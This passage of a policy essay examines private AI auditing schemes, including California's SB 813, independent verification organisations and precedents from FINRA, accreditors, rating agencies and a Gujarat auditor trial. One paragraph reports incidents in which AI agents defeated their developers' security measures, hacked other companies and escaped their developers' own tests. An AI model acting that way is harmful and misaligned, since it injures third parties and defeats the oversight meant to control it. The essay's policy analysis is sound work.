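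Another policy writer, Leicht, broadly supports Ball's vision in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, but warns that a company that believes it is about to transform the world may not care about later lawsuits, so it could leave the scheme just when oversight matters most. Leicht adds that government would need its own experts for such cases, and might neglect them if private bodies handled the everyday work. Fathom later decided to make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, which answers the first concern because a company could no longer leave.

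Leicht's second concern is national security. Governments might exempt strategically important models from private oversight, or make the private bodies meet security requirements so expensive that few could enter the market.

Third, Leicht argues that the plan works only if developers continue to fear lawsuits. If legislators made the courts more predictable, developers would have less reason to seek certification, so the plan's supporters would have a reason to oppose reform. Ball had said in a comment that he rejects the "casino" of random liability. Leicht replies that the plan leaves every uncertified developer exposed to it. He is right about the incentive, although a certificate could still help a developer win customers.

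Ball discussed injured third parties again in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He asked who is to blame if an AI system makes a mistake that its user could not have foreseen, and whether nobody is to blame if developers are immune. The baker would face much the same problem under Ball's 2025 framework.

### SB 813 loses its legal reward

The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that it was originally about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Legislators then replaced the text with Fathom's plan, including the affirmative defence, and set the MROs' licences at three years. A later 2025 version reduced the defence to a rebuttable presumption and required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for MROs.

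In January 2026 a new version of the bill replaced the attorney general with a state AI commission and the MROs with IVOs. The IVOs would still certify AI models, but the list of provisions in Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer includes any protection in court. The bill's opponents at that point included the Consumer Attorneys of California and business groups such as TechNet, a technology trade group, which complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". That complaint was reasonable, since the legal protection had been the main incentive.

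By the middle of the year, the bill gave the commission a larger role. The commission would write minimum standards for complying with state law, and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond the minimum. A California Assembly committee analysis described the IVOs as "super-auditors" that could assess systems against the advanced standards. This version was closer to Hadfield and Clark's design, because a public body would have decided what counted as safe.

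Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and its duty to write standards. They also stated that no company has to hire an IVO. The software trade association BSA (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed these changes in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill. The Senate gave final approval on August 30 by 37 votes to 0. Newsom signed the bill, SB 813, on September 9, though some commentators wrongly say it failed.

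### What an audit is worth under the new law

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, does not provide for certifying AI systems. California's Government Operations Agency designates qualified auditors as IVOs and can develop procedures for suspending them. IVOs may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must state on its website that it does not endorse any AI system.

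Only one sentence of the liability bargain remains. Under it, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The baker can therefore still win by proving that the developer was careless. The developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The audit might even help the baker, for instance if it found the fault and the developer ignored it.

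This probably changes little because, as a reader of Hyperdimensional pointed out, companies can cite compliance with industry standards as evidence of due care under existing negligence law. Ball's remedy for lenient certifiers also disappears, because Company A has no legal protection to lose if Regulator C loses its designation.

BSA worries that the sentence will have more effect than this. It argues that companies may feel pressure to get audits defensively, and that the law doesn't explain who identifies the standards or how. It asked for a guarantee that plaintiffs could not use the absence of an audit to establish negligence. The final law guarantees only that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. If BSA is right, companies will get audits for fear of looking careless, even though the law gives them no protection from lawsuits in return.

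SB 813 sets no limit on the number of IVOs. Connecticut has a more cautious approach, a pilot with at most five.

### From voluntary audits to a compulsory plan

The law gave the agency until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. Nine days after signing it, Newsom moved the deadline up to May 1, 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order also asked for advice on requiring large frontier developers to have their safety reports independently verified, to build a "kill switch" that an IVO would check regularly, and to let IVOs work inside their labs. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the order revives parts of a bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier, SB 1047. Ball's paper criticizes that bill for relying on negligence lawsuits.

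Newsom was responding partly to incidents in which AI agents had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies. Even Ball's safe harbour would have left developers liable for escapes from their own tests. The threat of lawsuits did not prevent these incidents, which somewhat supports Ball's doubts about tort law. But a voluntary certificate can't prevent such incidents either if the developer doesn't apply for one.

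The state published its recommendations on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the report. Its plan for compulsory testing resembles her original design with Clark more than Ball's.

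These are still recommendations. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported at the start of December that Newsom was planning another order so that agencies could start preparing for the new safety laws before the legislature passes them. Until those laws pass, hiring an IVO in California remains voluntary.

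## Older models: self-regulators, accreditors and paid auditors

Freedman's main historical examples are railway time and the internet's technical standards. In both cases, companies benefited from following the same rules as everyone else. But a company can often save money by ignoring safety rules, so brokerage regulators, hospital inspectors and pollution auditors are better tests of his scheme.

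### Railway clocks and internet protocols

According to Freedman, North America had at least 144 local times before the 1880s, and the confusion made passengers miss trains. The railway companies agreed on shared time zones in 1883, but the federal government didn't write them into law until 1918. Freedman's other example is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has developed the internet's basic protocols since 1986. It has no formal membership, and anyone can take part (Mueller and Yoo, *Taking Standards Seriously*, 2025). If a company ignores these protocols, its computers can't communicate with anyone else's, so nobody has to punish it.

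Both industries also had rules that companies were less eager to follow. Railway workers often lost fingers, and sometimes their lives, while coupling cars by hand. The car builders' association adopted a standard automatic coupler in the late 1880s, but many railways put off paying for it until Congress made automatic couplers compulsory in 1893. In 2000, the IETF recommended that network operators block traffic with forged return addresses, which attackers use to flood other people's websites. Blocking this traffic mainly protects other networks, and some operators still don't do it.

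Freedman's examples therefore support only half of his case. They show that private experts can write good technical rules and revise them without waiting for a legislature, but not that companies will obey rules that cost them money. Mueller and Yoo favor voluntary standards for AI but concede that such standards don't bind anyone and that industry can capture the process. They reply that voluntary standards should be compared with real governments, which also have faults.

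Fathom has since chosen closer precedents. Its *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes financial auditing as "perhaps the closest analogy" and mentions the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of public companies. The paper also calls for AI evaluators to be accredited, but doesn't discuss hospital or college accreditors. Early in the proposal's history, in 2019, Clark and Hadfield mentioned FINRA once, as a private body with delegated authority over its members.

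### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. Member firms fund it through fees that depend partly on their revenue and trading volume. FINRA's by-laws require more board members from outside the industry than from inside it, and the firms elect some of the industry members.

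The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most new FINRA rules after a public comment period, and it can also change the rules itself. A firm that FINRA fines or expels can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. Cato Institute (2026) describes a gradual transfer of authority from FINRA to the SEC, and accepts that some of it was justified, since FINRA can punish firms that have little choice but to belong.

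The courts also limit what Congress can delegate to a private body. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. Expulsion would probably have put the firm out of business before any government official looked at the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute in June 2025. Later that month, the Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private company helps calculate the program's charges, but a federal agency makes the final decisions, and the Court upheld the program for that reason.

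Under these rulings, private bodies that advise a government agency are less open to legal challenge than those that impose severe penalties themselves. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would probably survive a challenge because it can only make recommendations. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators can collect fines, so they would be more vulnerable unless companies could appeal to the government before a serious penalty took effect.

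FINRA differs from Freedman's original scheme in almost every respect except government supervision.

| | FINRA | Freedman's 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all brokerage firms, by law | AI companies that want a certificate |
| Number of bodies | One | Several |
| Choice of body | None | The company picks |
| Industry's role | Firms elect part of the board | Certifiers must be sufficiently independent of industry |
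| Who approves the rules | The SEC, in most cases | The certifier itself |

One advantage of FINRA's monopoly is that a brokerage firm can't escape a strict decision by moving to a more lenient regulator. But FINRA's members help govern it, and an AI version would have very few members. If five developers elected part of its board, each would have far more influence than one brokerage firm has among thousands.

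Such a body now has powerful supporters anyway, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). By September the Trump administration was reportedly considering one (Washington Examiner, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026).

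The regulation of lawyers in England and Wales is closer to regulatory markets. A public board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers, and Clark and Hadfield say it has all the features of their proposal. The solicitors' professional association had to separate its regulatory work from its advocacy for members before it could qualify. Nine regulators had approval in 2019, but most deal with one branch of the profession, so they compete much less than IVOs would.

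### Hospitals and colleges

Accreditors resemble IVOs more closely, because there are several of them and the institution chooses one. A US hospital must meet federal safety conditions before Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, will pay it. The hospital can either have a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor that the federal Medicare agency has approved. Most hospitals choose an accreditor, usually the Joint Commission.

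The government checks the accreditors by sending state inspectors to some of the same hospitals. The Government Accountability Office (2004), in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals*, examined 500 such checks from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 of the hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them in 123. The Medicare agency could do little about this because the Joint Commission got its status directly from Congress, an arrangement Congress ended in 2008.

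Private inspection may still do no worse than public inspection. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa, Feyman and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals, a difference too small to meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Death rates after surgery were the same. Hospitals choose their type of inspection, so other differences between them could be hiding an effect. The study also can't show how either group would have done without inspection.

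College students can receive federal grants and loans only if a private accreditor recognized by the Education Department has approved their college. One accreditor, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), had approved campuses of Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute, two large for-profit chains that collapsed in 2015 and 2016. The department withdrew its recognition of ACICS in December 2016, when ACICS still accredited more than 200 colleges.

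The department let the colleges keep their funding for up to 18 months while they looked for another accreditor. In 2018 a judge ruled that the department had ignored relevant evidence, and the next administration restored ACICS's recognition. The department withdrew it again in 2021 and rejected the final appeal in August 2022. By then only 27 colleges were affected, and they also got 18 months. ACICS has since closed.

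This is a mixed precedent for Ball's rule that all of a certifier's clients lose their protection together. The threat drove most colleges away from ACICS, as Ball would predict. But it came only after the two chains had failed, and it took almost six years to carry out. The government also spared the remaining clients the immediate loss that is supposed to make clients choose carefully. Cutting off aid would have hurt students who had done nothing wrong. Regulators would face similar pressure if hospitals or banks relied on an AI system whose verifier had lost its licence.

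### When the inspected company pays

Hospitals and colleges pay their accreditors, and AI developers would usually pay their IVOs. The most notorious failure of this arrangement involved the credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors paid for the ratings at first, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge bond issuers. Government rules also made good ratings a condition of selling bonds to many banks and pension funds, so issuers had to buy ratings whether or not investors trusted them.

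In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, according to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities given the top rating that year. Clark and Hadfield mainly blame poor oversight. The SEC had approved the rating agencies without supervising them and shielded them from lawsuits, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating their methods. A threat to withdraw an agency's approval was hardly credible because so many financial rules relied on the ratings.

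Clark and Hadfield also conclude that governments should protect competition between private regulators, since two agencies dominated the credit rating market. But Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the other two issued more generous ratings. Those ratings also became worse at predicting default. Adding more verifiers could have the same effect unless the government can detect leniency.

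Regulator and company were even closer in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused new flight-control software to push their noses down. An article in Fortune (2026) nevertheless uses Boeing to support the FRONTIER Act, arguing that the company wouldn't be the only one to decide whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly.

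Government inspectors had warned about the FAA's oversight years earlier. Clark and Hadfield report that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff who did certification work for the agency, and reviewed the work of only nine of them in 2014. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that Boeing had also withheld crucial information from the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of responding Boeing employees who did such certification work reported undue pressure.

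Clark and Hadfield suggest that an independent company could have done the checks under FAA supervision. Its inspectors would not have taken orders from Boeing's managers, which would have been an improvement. But there are few large aircraft makers, so the company might have depended on Boeing for most of its income.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paid inspectors comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution every year. The state regulator certified the auditors and could disqualify them, but each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) describe the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator for two years and randomly placed about half of 473 factories under a different system:

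- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other inspectors repeated a sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference was due to their incentives, not their skill or character. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

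Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the trial how much random assignment would achieve alone. But the trial does show that licensing inspectors is not enough when the inspected company can choose among them and nobody rechecks their work.

AI evaluators may depend even more on their clients, because the client often helps write the test. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, told Fathom that she works with the client to define good performance "a hundred percent of the time". A second team could repeat her tests, as the inspectors in Gujarat repeated measurements, but that would not reveal whether she had left out an important danger.

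### Who else could pay or choose

One remedy is to let companies keep choosing their inspectors but have the government inspect those inspectors. The PCAOB does this for financial audits. In 2023 its staff found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, although they deliberately examine many risky ones. Clark and Hadfield prefer the example of an international program for medical devices, in which manufacturers pay private auditors and government officials watch some of the audits. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, but Clark and Hadfield said it was too early to judge whether the program worked.

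The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse, rather than the developer, choose the auditor for each audit. The clearinghouse would also accredit auditors and collect fees from companies that opt in. Tech Policy Press published a similar plan for a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. Of all the remedies, these two are the closest to what worked in Gujarat. But unless the law makes audits compulsory, a developer can avoid an unwelcome auditor by not taking part.

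The Senate voted for this solution in 2010. A board would have chosen the rating agency for each new security of the kind that had failed in the financial crisis. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it, so issuers still choose their rating agencies.

LawAI's critique of the IVO model, published by AI Frontiers, recommends compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. Freedman's favorite precedent, Underwriters Laboratories, fits this argument quite well because the fire insurers that backed it in its early years had to pay when buildings burned.

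Insurance doesn't always reduce harm, however. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers made their clients safer and others in which they failed to. One complication is that a company can't pay for damage beyond what it owns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster and the developer's policy covers $1 billion. The expected loss is $500 million for society but only $10 million for the insurer, so the insurer wouldn't spend $20 million on an inspection that eliminated the danger.

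Insurers may also need verifiers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check such things. An IVO could do these checks with the insurer, rather than the developer, as its client.

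Fathom accepts that auditors have a serious conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them. In June it criticized OpenAI's plan for letting developers hire their own auditors, and called for a government-licensed corps of evaluators with rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. Fathom also quotes Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, who says that a "pay-for-play business" will always look biased and that accreditors should therefore supervise the auditors. These safeguards would help, but they don't stop a developer from picking the most lenient verifier that still qualifies.

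Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to control the conflict, and they treat the rating agencies and Boeing as cases where that oversight failed. Hadfield is not neutral, since her CV lists a position as senior advisor to Fathom (Hadfield 2026). Still, the Gujarat trial partly supports their view, because the new system included regular checks on the auditors' work.

Assigning verifiers would remove the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to make regulation cheaper and more inventive. A clearinghouse could replace some of that competition by giving more work to verifiers who find faults that others miss, much as the trial paid auditors more for accuracy.
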